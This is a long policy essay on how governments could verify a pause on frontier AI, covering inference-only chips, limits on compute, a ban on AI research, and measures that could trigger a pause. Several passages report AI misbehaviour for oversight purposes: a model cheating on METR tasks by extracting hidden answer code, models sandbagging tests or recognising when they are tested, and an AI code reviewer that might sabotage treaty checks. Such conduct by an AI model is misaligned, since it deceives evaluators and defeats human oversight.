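The other three layers, whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence gathering, need no new technology. People have to prepare the data, start the run and repair the machines, and any of them could tell inspectors about it. Whistleblower schemes would need to protect them from their own government as well as their employer. Interviewers could look for contradictions between employees' accounts. They might also use better lie detectors if anyone develops them, though governments could abuse these. Intelligence agencies could work without the other side's permission, but a third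 country might not believe their claims.

How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret. If each person has a 2 percent chance of revealing it in a year, independently of the others, a project known to 50 people has a 64 percent chance of exposure that year, and one known to ten people has an 18 percent chance. Hidden work on a declared cluster may need fewer accomplices than a secret data centre, because the building, its power supply and most of its technicians already have an innocent explanation.

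The inspectors AI Frontiers wants to place inside laboratories could read company messages and work logs. This access would make it much harder to keep a project to ten people, since the inspectors could ask who was using each cluster and check the answer against the logs. They would also see a great deal unrelated to cheating.

According to the six-layer study, states could eventually become confident about each other's large-scale AI work, and the staff-based layers could provide some assurance quickly. Cheaters will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, according to the study. In late 2026, a government that wanted more certainty than the staff-based layers could provide would have to ask for some chips to be switched off.

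### The hardwired pause

A proposal from October 2026 would avoid much of this difficulty by changing the chips. In a working paper, 26 researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere called for a "hardwired pause" on frontier training, lasting perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Owners would phase out their old chips as the new ones became available. Inspectors could then worry less about what a chip was doing, because most chips would be unable to train frontier models.

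The plan focuses on production, and *The Closing Window* also says that new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, told Nautilus that the full ten years would require both the United States and China to take part, ideally with other countries.

Inference-only chips can take several forms, which differ in ways that matter for inspection. At one extreme, the manufacturer builds a model's weights permanently into the circuits. The start-up Taalas has made such a chip, the HC1, which runs only Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) reports that the HC1 produces about 17,000 tokens a second, 48 times as many as Nvidia's GPUs, while *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) puts the advantage at tenfold. In August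 the chipmaker AMD said it would buy Taalas.

The HC1 shows that such chips are possible, but only for a small model. If the number of chips grew in proportion to the model's size, a model with a trillion parameters would need 125 of them. Owners would have to buy new chips to make more than small additions to the model, which makes the design unattractive while developers release better models every few months. A pause would remove that drawback. The design would also make a dangerous fault harder to correct if someone discovered it after the model had been built into millions of chips.

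*Exstill* (2026) describes a more flexible chip, with circuits arranged for one type of model and weights that the owner can load. Its designers present this as an advantage because the owner can switch to a newly trained model of the same type without buying a new chip. Under a treaty, however, a chip that cannot train models could still run a forbidden one. Governments could require a lock that accepts only approved weights, but it would have to withstand attack by a state with the chip in its own laboratory, so some of the security problems of ordinary chips would return.

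A third approach is to leave out or restrict operations that training needs. Training involves working backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, then making the changes and sharing them with other chips. A chip can generate text without doing any of this. Yuan and Long found that text generation needs much memory and little arithmetic, which also suggests that a chip with less arithmetic capacity could be cheap, good at generating text and poor at training.

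According to Holliday, neither people nor AI systems could use chips with permanent weights to train new models, so the chips would block recursive self-improvement through training. That seems right for training on the chips themselves. They would also interrupt reinforcement learning, which needs the updated model to produce each new round of attempts. But the chips could still generate data for training a different model elsewhere and run agents that search for better training methods.

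### Checking the old chips in the meantime

Until inference-only chips were plentiful, governments would have to monitor existing chips with the imperfect methods already described. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician and another co-author, told Nautilus that the tools are still being developed and will take time to become reliable. He thinks this matters less than it seems because a frontier advance would need so many chips. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Fithian compares hiding a run like this to stealing the Louvre's whole Renaissance collection rather than just the *Mona Lisa*, which a thief might get away with.

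The comparison is convincing for a country with few chips, but less so for one with many. Suppose a country has a million declared chips, and inspectors relying on power meters and recomputation cannot rule out hidden work amounting to 5.9 percent of the total. That work could equal the output of 59,000 chips. If Astra's training took 100,000 chips five months, 59,000 chips could repeat it in eight or nine. The real risk is smaller, because the cheater would have to coordinate the work across many buildings and keep everyone involved quiet. Inspectors would still need several kinds of check, and could not depend on the size of the run alone.

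### Could a hardwired pause last ten years?

*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, an October 2026 essay by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday that Mint published in English, says a pause could last a decade or more, depending on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient. At recent rates, training would become too efficient for a pause of that length long before the decade was over.

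The computer scientist David Krueger (2026) says in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips. If they missed 0.1 percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch counted, about 20,000 would remain hidden. The table shows how many chips a cheater would need to match Astra in six months if the compute required kept falling threefold each year, the estimate the draft treaty relies on.

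| Years after the pause began | Chips needed to match Astra in six months |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83,000 |
| 1 | 28,000 |
| 2 | 9,300 |
| 5 | 340 |
| 10 | 1 or 2 |

On these assumptions, 20,000 hidden chips would be enough to match Astra after about 15 months. A government might worry only about a much larger run, because matching a model that everyone already has may not be very useful. Even a run with ten times Astra's compute would come within reach of the same chips about two years later, some three and a half years into the pause. For the chips to remain insufficient for ten years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 15 percent a year for a run matching Astra, or 45 percent a year for the larger run. By the same measure, a threefold reduction in the compute required is an improvement of 200 percent.

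The calculation is unfair to the proposal in two ways. First, one cheater probably wouldn't control every chip the census missed. Second, progress in training methods would probably slow, because researchers test new methods on the chips that the pause would take away. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, since agents on inference-only chips could continue some of the work. Eichengreen's essay also suggests internationally supervised "scientific preserves" where researchers could keep using training-capable chips for declared projects, and some of the results might help cheaters.

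The 99.9 percent figure also looks optimistic. Fithian is confident in it because chips are expensive business equipment, so companies record their purchases and report them to the tax authorities. Those records would help a government find chips in its own country but not check a rival's declaration. Epoch's central estimate of the stock of smuggled chips is more than 30 times the number that a 99.9 percent census would miss. The essay acknowledges that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census.

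*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models the same problem with two rival countries. As compute grows, a country that cheats reaches the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both sides for about 19 months, or 32 months if they also halve the cost of monitoring and carry out matching safety research that each can verify. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions. A hardwired pause would stop most of the growth in training compute that limits cooperation in the model. But more efficient training would also help a cheater reach the frontier sooner, and controls on chip factories would not prevent those efficiency gains. To last ten years, a hardwired pause would probably have to restrict research on training methods as well.

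## Can a halt to AI research itself be checked?

Governments could lower their limits on chips and training runs each year to keep up with more efficient training, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers. They could instead ban the research that makes the limits obsolete. Inspectors would then have to find out what people, and increasingly AI systems, are working on.

### How quickly a compute limit erodes

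Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a developer could train an equally capable model with a third of that compute next year and a ninth the year after. The table compares this rate with two faster ones.

| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²³ |
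| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Tenfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²¹ |

The model would come within the draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after a little over four years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate.

Nobody knows the true rate of algorithmic progress. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists later estimates of sixfold and sixteenfold. Its writer's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few models to compare. One of the estimates assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, and dropping that assumption could make the measured growth up to nine times slower.

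Much of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares advances in model design since GPT-2 with advances in public datasets and attributes more of the progress to the data, though it says it would be naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation does not take a developer beyond the larger model, but it lets someone with a small cluster reproduce what once needed a big one. A research ban that covered algorithms but not data would still allow developers to improve datasets and distill models.

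All these rates come from years when AI research was legal and well funded, and developers had more compute each year. Under a ban, efficiency should improve more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends partly on how much researchers can do with the few chips that inspectors miss.

### How much compute a new idea needs

Governments might need to ban some AI research separately from controlling chips, because researchers can develop some useful ideas with only a few chips. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading public models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He estimated how much computing each one had taken from the paper that introduced it. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100s, and the draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unregistered.

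All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second could repeat in 28 hours. A quarter of the 36 innovations took almost no computation to test, because they produce the same result as an older method, only faster. But some of these needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a way of spreading a model across many chips, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

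Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His method leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything after pretraining, so his figures understate the compute the research used. But researchers with few chips would use them more carefully. The hardware behind each innovation has also been roughly doubling each year. If that continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s. That would make research easier to notice, but a site of that size is still hard to find from outside.

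*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that small clusters are less useful than this implies. By one estimate, training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team trained small models with and without various improvements from those years, and found that the improvements together gave less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from two changes that help more as training runs get bigger. One was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The other was a better rule for dividing compute between model size and amount of data. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The two changes contributed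 about 1,300-fold, and everything else multiplied that by only 2.6.

If this is right, much of the measured progress came from applying a few ideas at larger scale, and that progress would slow once a treaty stopped training runs from growing. A hidden laboratory would also have trouble recognising a good idea, since a method that helps only in huge runs may look useless in a small one.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the difference into two formulas. In the usual one, capability *C* is the quality of the algorithms *A* times the training compute *T*:

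*C* = *A* × *T*

In an extreme version of what Gundlach's team found, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to make use of them:

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If a treaty held *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 would double capability under either formula. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 would multiply capability by ten under the first formula but add nothing under the second.

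There are two reasons for caution. First, Gundlach's largest model had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a formula to data on published models and found little sign that such scale effects mattered. Second, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their employers kept buying more chips. Under a cap, they would look for methods that suit small runs.

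Barnett and Gundlach measure different things, so both could be right. Someone with eight chips could have invented half of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 without being able to tell which were worth a run on 100,000 chips. A compute limit would therefore slow research and leave a cheater with many untested ideas. But it would not stop people from having ideas, and one that works at small scale could still undermine the limit.

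### Scher's 28 mechanisms

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a research ban. It uses the draft treaty's ban as its example but leaves open exactly which research an agreement should forbid.

He considers three kinds of violator. The first is a state running a secret project with excellent security and perhaps a hidden data centre. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which is very good at building AI but generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps ideologically motivated, which would probably make slow progress unless it discovered a completely new approach.

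| Target | Mechanisms | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects (8) | Whistleblowers; intelligence on known suspects; searches for unknown ones; interviews; international search warrants; public orders from leaders to comply; lie detection; sting operations | Somebody has to talk or leave a trace |
| Declared organisations (12) | AI-assisted code review; resident auditors; monitoring software on work computers; checks on chip-design tools; checks on chip factories; signed statements from staff; review of research plans; review before publication; teaching researchers the rules; record-keeping; tests for unexplained gains in capability; secure workplaces | Inspectors have to know that the organisation exists |
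| Declared chips (5) | Looking for new methods in training runs; monitoring inference; checking training data; looking for forbidden experiments; allowing only approved models | Inspectors have to know where the chips are |
| The spread of know-how (3) | Preventing the development of AI that can do AI research; preventing its spread; keeping existing methods and data secret | Many methods and models are already public |

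Scher acknowledges that five of these are not verification in the usual sense. For example, a president's public order that officials not take part in secret projects may make such projects less likely, but it does not prove that none exist.

A legal ban would deter much AI research even before inspections began, because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors avoid funding crimes. Scher guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe that governments will enforce the ban.

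A fall of that size might not be enough for a ten-year pause. If 10 percent of the effort remained and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly improvement in efficiency would become about 12 percent, just below the limit of about 15 percent a year calculated earlier for a ten-year hardwired pause. But progress might slow less than effort does, because the people who carry on could choose the most promising problems. If it followed the square root of effort, efficiency would still improve by 41 percent a year. If today's rate is tenfold rather than threefold, efficiency would improve by 26 percent a year even if progress slowed in proportion to effort. A research ban would gain a lot of time on any of these assumptions, but a ten-year pause would probably need the lower end of Scher's range.

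Scher says that some of his mechanisms are not ready for use and that others may prove undesirable. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded the technology behind several of these mechanisms. They found no technical obstacles to whistleblower schemes or to tracking where key researchers are. They judged that auditors inside companies needed significant work and that automated auditors lacked even working prototypes. Those grades are from July 2025. AI tools that review code for bugs have since become common, but nobody has shown that they can check compliance with a treaty.

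### Finding secret research

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the best defence against covert projects. He suggests copying the whistleblower scheme run by the SEC, the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can stay anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation. Other countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which matters more when the employer is a government. The SEC funds its rewards from fines, but a state caught running a secret project is unlikely to pay one, so the other parties would need to set money aside for rewards.

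Interviews could reach people who would never volunteer information. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials would question researchers who used to do work it forbids or who now do similar work. The number of people is manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also quote an Amazon research head who would trust fewer than 150 people in the world to build a frontier model with a very large budget. Inspectors could also track where such people work and investigate if, for example, 20 of them left their jobs in the same month and none could convincingly explain what they did next.

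A researcher's own government may sit in on the interview to prevent mistreatment, and someone working on a state secret is unlikely to reveal it in front of an official of that state. Interviews should therefore work better against companies and rogue groups than against governments.

Inspectors with a specific suspicion would want to search offices and computers. Researchers tend to keep notes and records of experiments, so a search has a good chance of finding something. Scher proposes that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, issue the warrants. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, but no country has used this power. The draft treaty is weaker because its council must approve each inspection of this kind by consensus. The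 United States and China would both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of itself.

### Checking known laboratories

A company that used to build frontier models would still have the staff and skills to continue, and might be doing legal work that looks very similar to the banned research. Scher wants the inspectorate to place full-time auditors inside such companies, as the American nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978. But auditors at an AI company would have to understand experiments that nobody has done before, rather than check a plant against known safety rules.

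A hypothetical example shows how much depends on that understanding. Suppose a company runs 2,000 experiments a week, 20 of which are forbidden, and auditors examine 100 at random. If they always recognised a forbidden experiment, they would have a 64 percent chance of catching at least one in a week. If they recognised only one in five, the chance would fall to 18 percent in a week but reach 87 percent over ten weeks. Even mediocre auditors could expose a long research programme, provided its disguise did not fool them in the same way every time, but they would probably miss a single good idea that took a week to test.

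AI systems could examine everything instead of a sample. Under Scher's proposal, a program would read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at a high-risk company and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. Human inspectors would not see the rest, so the company would reveal less of its work. But with so much material to review, even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If staff made 100,000 changes to code in a week, ten of them forbidden, a reviewer that caught 90 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 1 percent of permitted changes would produce nine real alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Inspectors could check that many, but they would have to read a good deal of permitted code to do it.

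Inspectors would also need to know that the program had reviewed the code that actually ran. They could combine the review with the checks on declared chips by requiring a fingerprint of the reviewed code to match a fingerprint of what the chips executed. The reviewer is itself an AI, so governments that paused because they did not trust advanced AI would be relying on AI to tell them whether the pause was holding. A company might find wording that tricks the reviewer, and Scher mentions the possibility that the AI might deliberately sabotage the checks.

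The draft treaty also includes a search for unapproved methods in declared training runs, which Scher considers especially valuable. Someone who finds a better training method in a small hidden laboratory will eventually want to use it on a large model, and most large clusters should be monitored. This fits well with what Gundlach's team found, since cheaters who most need a large cluster to test an idea are also the most likely to reveal it to an inspector.

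Inspectors could also test companies' models at intervals. If training and research have both stopped, the models should stop improving, so an unexplained gain would suggest cheating. Scher treats such a gain only as a reason to investigate further, because researchers can't predict capabilities well from compute and methods, and some models can now tell when someone is testing them.

### When AI agents do the research

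Most of these methods assume that research needs people. That was a safe assumption when the draft treaty appeared in November 2025. The draft said that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up AI development much by inference alone. Less than a year later, Anthropic said Claude led about a quarter of its research and development work. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

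A project run by AI agents has fewer people who might talk. In the earlier example, a project known to 50 people had a 64 percent chance of exposure within a year. If three people and a cluster of agents could do the same work, the chance would fall to 6 percent. Interviews and checks on where researchers work would also be less useful, because the project could run without well-known scientists.

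Running the agents would not take many chips either. Anthropic's agents used about $18,000 of compute on the problem of supervising a stronger model. If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, that is 6,000 hours of use, or about 16 days on a cluster of 16. The draft treaty would let anyone own that cluster without registering it, though the owner would also need the weights of a capable enough model, and the experiments that the agents designed were small. Scher regards secret data centres as the hardest problem because a hidden site could run both the agents and their experiments.

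At declared sites, inspectors would have to read what the AI agents wrote, because the agents' work looks like any other inference. Scher proposes using classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to check every user request, model response and tool use. AI companies already run such classifiers to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. Extending them to AI research would be fairly easy, but proving to a foreign inspector that they check every request would be much harder.

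People would also try to disguise their requests. A user could ask an agent to make a weather-forecasting network train faster, then apply the answer to a language model. A stricter classifier would catch more of these requests but also flag many harmless ones. If a service handled a billion requests a day and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 percent, it would raise 10 million false alarms daily, far more than people could check.

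Another approach is to let chips run only approved models, and to approve only models that can't do AI research. For new models, Scher suggests limiting code to perhaps 5 percent of the training data and requiring the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research skill. But nobody can reliably prove that a model lacks an ability, and the nearest precedent, the software locks that film and music companies use against piracy, has a poor record. Excluding every model that can help with AI research would also exclude most of what developers now sell, because the best models of late 2026 are popular largely for writing good software, which is much of what an AI researcher does. It would also break the draft treaty's promise that people could keep using existing models.

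Developers could instead train their models to refuse to help with AI research. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated this as technically ready, and it would deter casual users. But anyone with a copy of a model's weights could try to remove the refusal through further training, and the weights of some capable models are already public.

Automating AI research helps inspectors in two ways. People object less to constant surveillance of software than of scientists, although an inspector who reads an agent's work also sees its user's requests, which limits the privacy advantage. Agents on monitored chips also have to write out their instructions, code and results, whereas a human researcher can work on a problem without writing anything down. Automation probably makes a research ban easier to check at declared sites and harder to check everywhere else. The loss outweighs the gain, because a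 determined cheater can choose to work at an undeclared site.

### Separating safety research from capabilities research

The draft treaty would restrict several kinds of AI research, including work on better training methods, distributed training and more efficient chips. Some of this research could continue under monitoring, and the rest would have to stop. Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it did not make AI more capable in general.

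It is hard to know in advance whether a research project will advance AI towards superintelligence. Several techniques developed to make models behave better also made them more useful. Barnett counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, among the sources of algorithmic progress after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues list constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, among techniques that enable new capabilities. A cautious official enforcing a ban might have stopped both.

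A good solution to the problem that Anthropic gave its agents might help people control systems more capable than themselves, but it would also be a better way to train powerful AI, because it would bring out more of a strong model's ability.

For borderline work, Scher proposes that researchers register their plans and that reviewers, probably with AI assistance, check the plans before work begins and the results before publication. Medical researchers in the United States already need similar approval for studies on people, though that process is slow. Registration would also make violations clearer. If a forbidden experiment went ahead, either the reviewers had misjudged it or the researcher had bypassed review, and bypassing review would be hard to explain as an accident.

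Reviewers would still make mistakes, either by being too lenient and letting developers relabel their work as safety research, or by being too strict and blocking the research that a pause is supposed to allow time for. Excessive strictness is easier to overlook, because nobody sees the discoveries that blocked projects would have led to. A ban limited to relatively concrete things, such as new pretraining methods and distributed training, would let some capabilities research through, but it would be much easier to enforce fairly than one that requires officials to predict where an idea will lead.

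### The people who would be watched

Scher accepts that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, suppression of legitimate research or general surveillance. The danger varies a lot between mechanisms. A whistleblower hotline threatens hardly anyone, but monitoring software on researchers' computers, or a rule that they work in secure rooms without their own phones, would put civilian scientists under conditions that people normally accept only when they take a job that involves secrets.

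False alarms also do more damage when they concern people. An inspector can clear a harmless line of code in minutes, but a researcher under suspicion may face a search or lose a job. If 10,000 researchers took a lie-detector test that wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest people, about 500 of them would come under suspicion. The CIA requires such tests of its staff, even though scientists have not established that they work for screening. Scher thinks even an unreliable test could usefully prompt further investigation, but the harm from false alarms is a strong argument for keeping lie detectors out of the system.

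The United States has restricted what scientists may say before. American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Until 1996 the United States also classed encryption methods as military goods and restricted their export. Officials had judged that research by its danger and had not foreseen how widely people would need encryption, which ordinary people now depend on whenever they pay for something online.

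Defenders of a ban can reply that it would affect few people. Watching 5,000 specialists would be intrusive but limited if searches required a judge's approval and the specialists had a right of appeal. Scher and colleagues also point to kinder methods. From 1994, an international centre funded civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists so they would not need to sell their skills, and governments could do the same for AI researchers who lost their jobs.

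That reply depends on frontier research remaining a rare skill. Each model that helps less expert users design and run experiments increases the number of people who could do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the world has 47 million professional software developers. If most of them could do useful AI research with an agent's help, governments would have to either watch tens of millions of ordinary people or control the models they use.

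## What evidence would start a pause, and what would end it?

Inspectors under a missile treaty can count missiles and compare the total with an agreed limit. A pause meant to begin before recursive self-improvement also needs a measure, but there is no standard one for how far AI has taken over AI research. The parties would need to agree in advance on what evidence obliges them all to stop. That evidence could be the share of research that AI leads, how much AI speeds up research, how long a task models can complete, or the results of tests for dangerous abilities, but much of it comes from the companies that would have to stop.

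### The share of research that AI leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct measure available. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates how far AI has automated each one. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Level 4 is the level at which Anthropic says that Claude "leads". At level 5, AI needs little or no human involvement. Anthropic rated its own work from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

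When a pause would start depends heavily on the level chosen for the trigger. In August 2026, AI was at level 3 or above for more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research and development work, but at level 4 for only 26 percent. A trigger of "half the work" would therefore already have started a pause if it used level 3, but not if it used level 4.

A company could also change its score by changing the list of tasks. If AI leads three tasks out of ten, its share is 30 percent. If the company splits one of the other seven into four, AI leads three out of 13, or 23 percent. A fixed list would prevent this but would go out of date. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to write summary memos for each other, and may make progress in ways that a list of human tasks would miss.

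Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to grade AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A company over the limit could therefore dispute one rating after another. Rivals would not believe that a company was under the limit until it showed inspectors its internal messages. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor its main metrics.

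A high share also doesn't prove that research is going much faster. If AI made 26 percent of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

### A doubling of the pace of progress

A trigger based on speed would be closer to what people fear. The parties could agree to stop once AI had doubled the pace of progress for, say, six months in a row. To measure this, someone has to estimate how fast a laboratory would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe.

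METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how close such a judgement could be. It attributed about 80 percent of a twofold speed-up in a year to AI. If that means 80 percent of the added pace, AI made progress 1.8 times as fast, slightly short of the trigger. But METR's plausible range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, which by the same calculation would put AI's contribution between 1.24 and 2.6 times.

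The starting point also matters, because Anthropic was already using AI a year earlier. If AI had made research 1.2 times as fast by then, its total speedup would be 1.8 × 1.2, or almost 2.2, and the trigger would have been met. So Anthropic and a rival could accept every number in METR's assessment and still disagree about whether to stop.

Companies can ask their staff instead, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its best model as without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, and notes METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

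An earlier, much smaller survey of 16 employees was Anthropic's main evidence in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace the company's entry-level researchers. Anthropic relied on the survey because the model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all said that a model could not do the job, as many as one in six of their colleagues might think it could.

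In its original review, METR (2026) also criticised the survey's wording and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It judged the report's evidence inadequate but, based on its own tests and the model's record in public use, agreed that the risk was very low. A treaty would have to specify what happens when an assessor accepts a company's conclusion but rejects the evidence for it.

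### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR tests models from different companies on the same software tasks, so its results are easier to compare than the companies' own indices. The results can still depend heavily on METR's scoring method.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

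| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

If the trigger were 40 hours, or one working week, OpenAI could continue under the standard method but would have to stop under either of the others. OpenAI could argue that a model that steals an answer has not done the task, and a rival could reply that breaking into a test takes skill. The standard method would also give a developer near the limit less reason to stop its model from cheating, because every cheating attempt that METR detects lowers the score.

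METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Time horizons also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code without a clear definition of success.

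METR is independent of OpenAI, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve what METR published. METR says it understood that they were checking for confidential information, and that its conclusions did not change. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on private information, and METR warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. If a treaty used these tests as a trigger, the company being tested could not have that right.

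### Tests for dangerous abilities

Companies already set themselves limits based on what their models can do. OpenAI sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for cyber, biological and chemical, and self-improvement abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the GPT-5.6 models as High in the first two and below High in self-improvement. The parties could agree to stop when any model crossed the self-improvement threshold, but at present OpenAI sets that threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it.

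If a company trained a model to do badly on the tests, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training the model further on research tasks, to bring out any hidden ability, and by using AI to search the company's work for signs of such training. Tests also stop being useful once models reach the maximum score, as Opus 4.6 did. And because tests measure a model separately from the company that uses it, they can't establish how much of the company's research the model is doing.

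### Combining several measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 metrics and warn that none is sufficient alone. The metrics include how researchers spend their time, the share of the research budget not spent on staff, and how often AI systems subvert the work. Companies could report the more sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

The rule for combining measures matters as much as the measures. Suppose there are three, and each has a 70 percent chance of detecting dangerous automation and a 10 percent chance of a false alarm. If any one of them can start a pause, the parties have a 97 percent chance of detecting the danger, but also a 27 percent chance of pausing when there is no danger. If two have to agree, those chances fall to 78 percent and 3 percent. These figures assume that the measures fail independently, which is unlikely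 if they all rely on records from one company.

More data may not produce agreement about the danger. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so they could interpret the same new evidence differently. This is a good reason to set a numerical trigger in advance. Governments that disagree about whether automating 50 percent of AI research is dangerous could still agree to stop when they reach that level.

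### Where to set the threshold

An early threshold would stop a lot of harmless work, but a late one could leave very little time to act. If the share of work led by AI followed an S-shaped curve from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, roughly the path of Anthropic's index, it would reach 50 percent less than two months later. If the parties set the trigger at 50 percent and then took three months to confirm the reading and stop, the pause would begin with AI leading about 85 percent of the work. Two readings are too few to predict the real path, but they show how quickly the time to act could run out.

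The AI Futures Project would begin aggressive pacing at roughly the point it calls Automated Coder, when a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up using AI. This threshold is easy to understand but hard for inspectors to verify, because no company has to make that choice. The group's members give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for reaching it. Some members think starting aggressive pacing immediately would clearly help, while others think it would help slightly or make little difference.

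The group's main argument against waiting is that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one. A government might also change its mind while it waits, and starting earlier would give it more practice. But pacing early mostly adds time while AI is still fairly weak. The group thinks time is worth more later, when the risk is higher and AI systems can do more of the safety research. A country acting alone could also use up its lead over its rivals before the most dangerous stage.

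A pause that began only once AI research was fully automated would almost certainly come too late. Epoch AI notes that AI could substantially speed up research well before then, and METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking this possibility.

Two thresholds would work better than one. At the lower threshold, companies would slow development, admit inspectors and let outsiders repeat the measurements. At the higher one, they would stop development. A false alarm at the lower threshold would do relatively little harm, and the parties could settle most disputes about measurement before they had to decide whether to halt.

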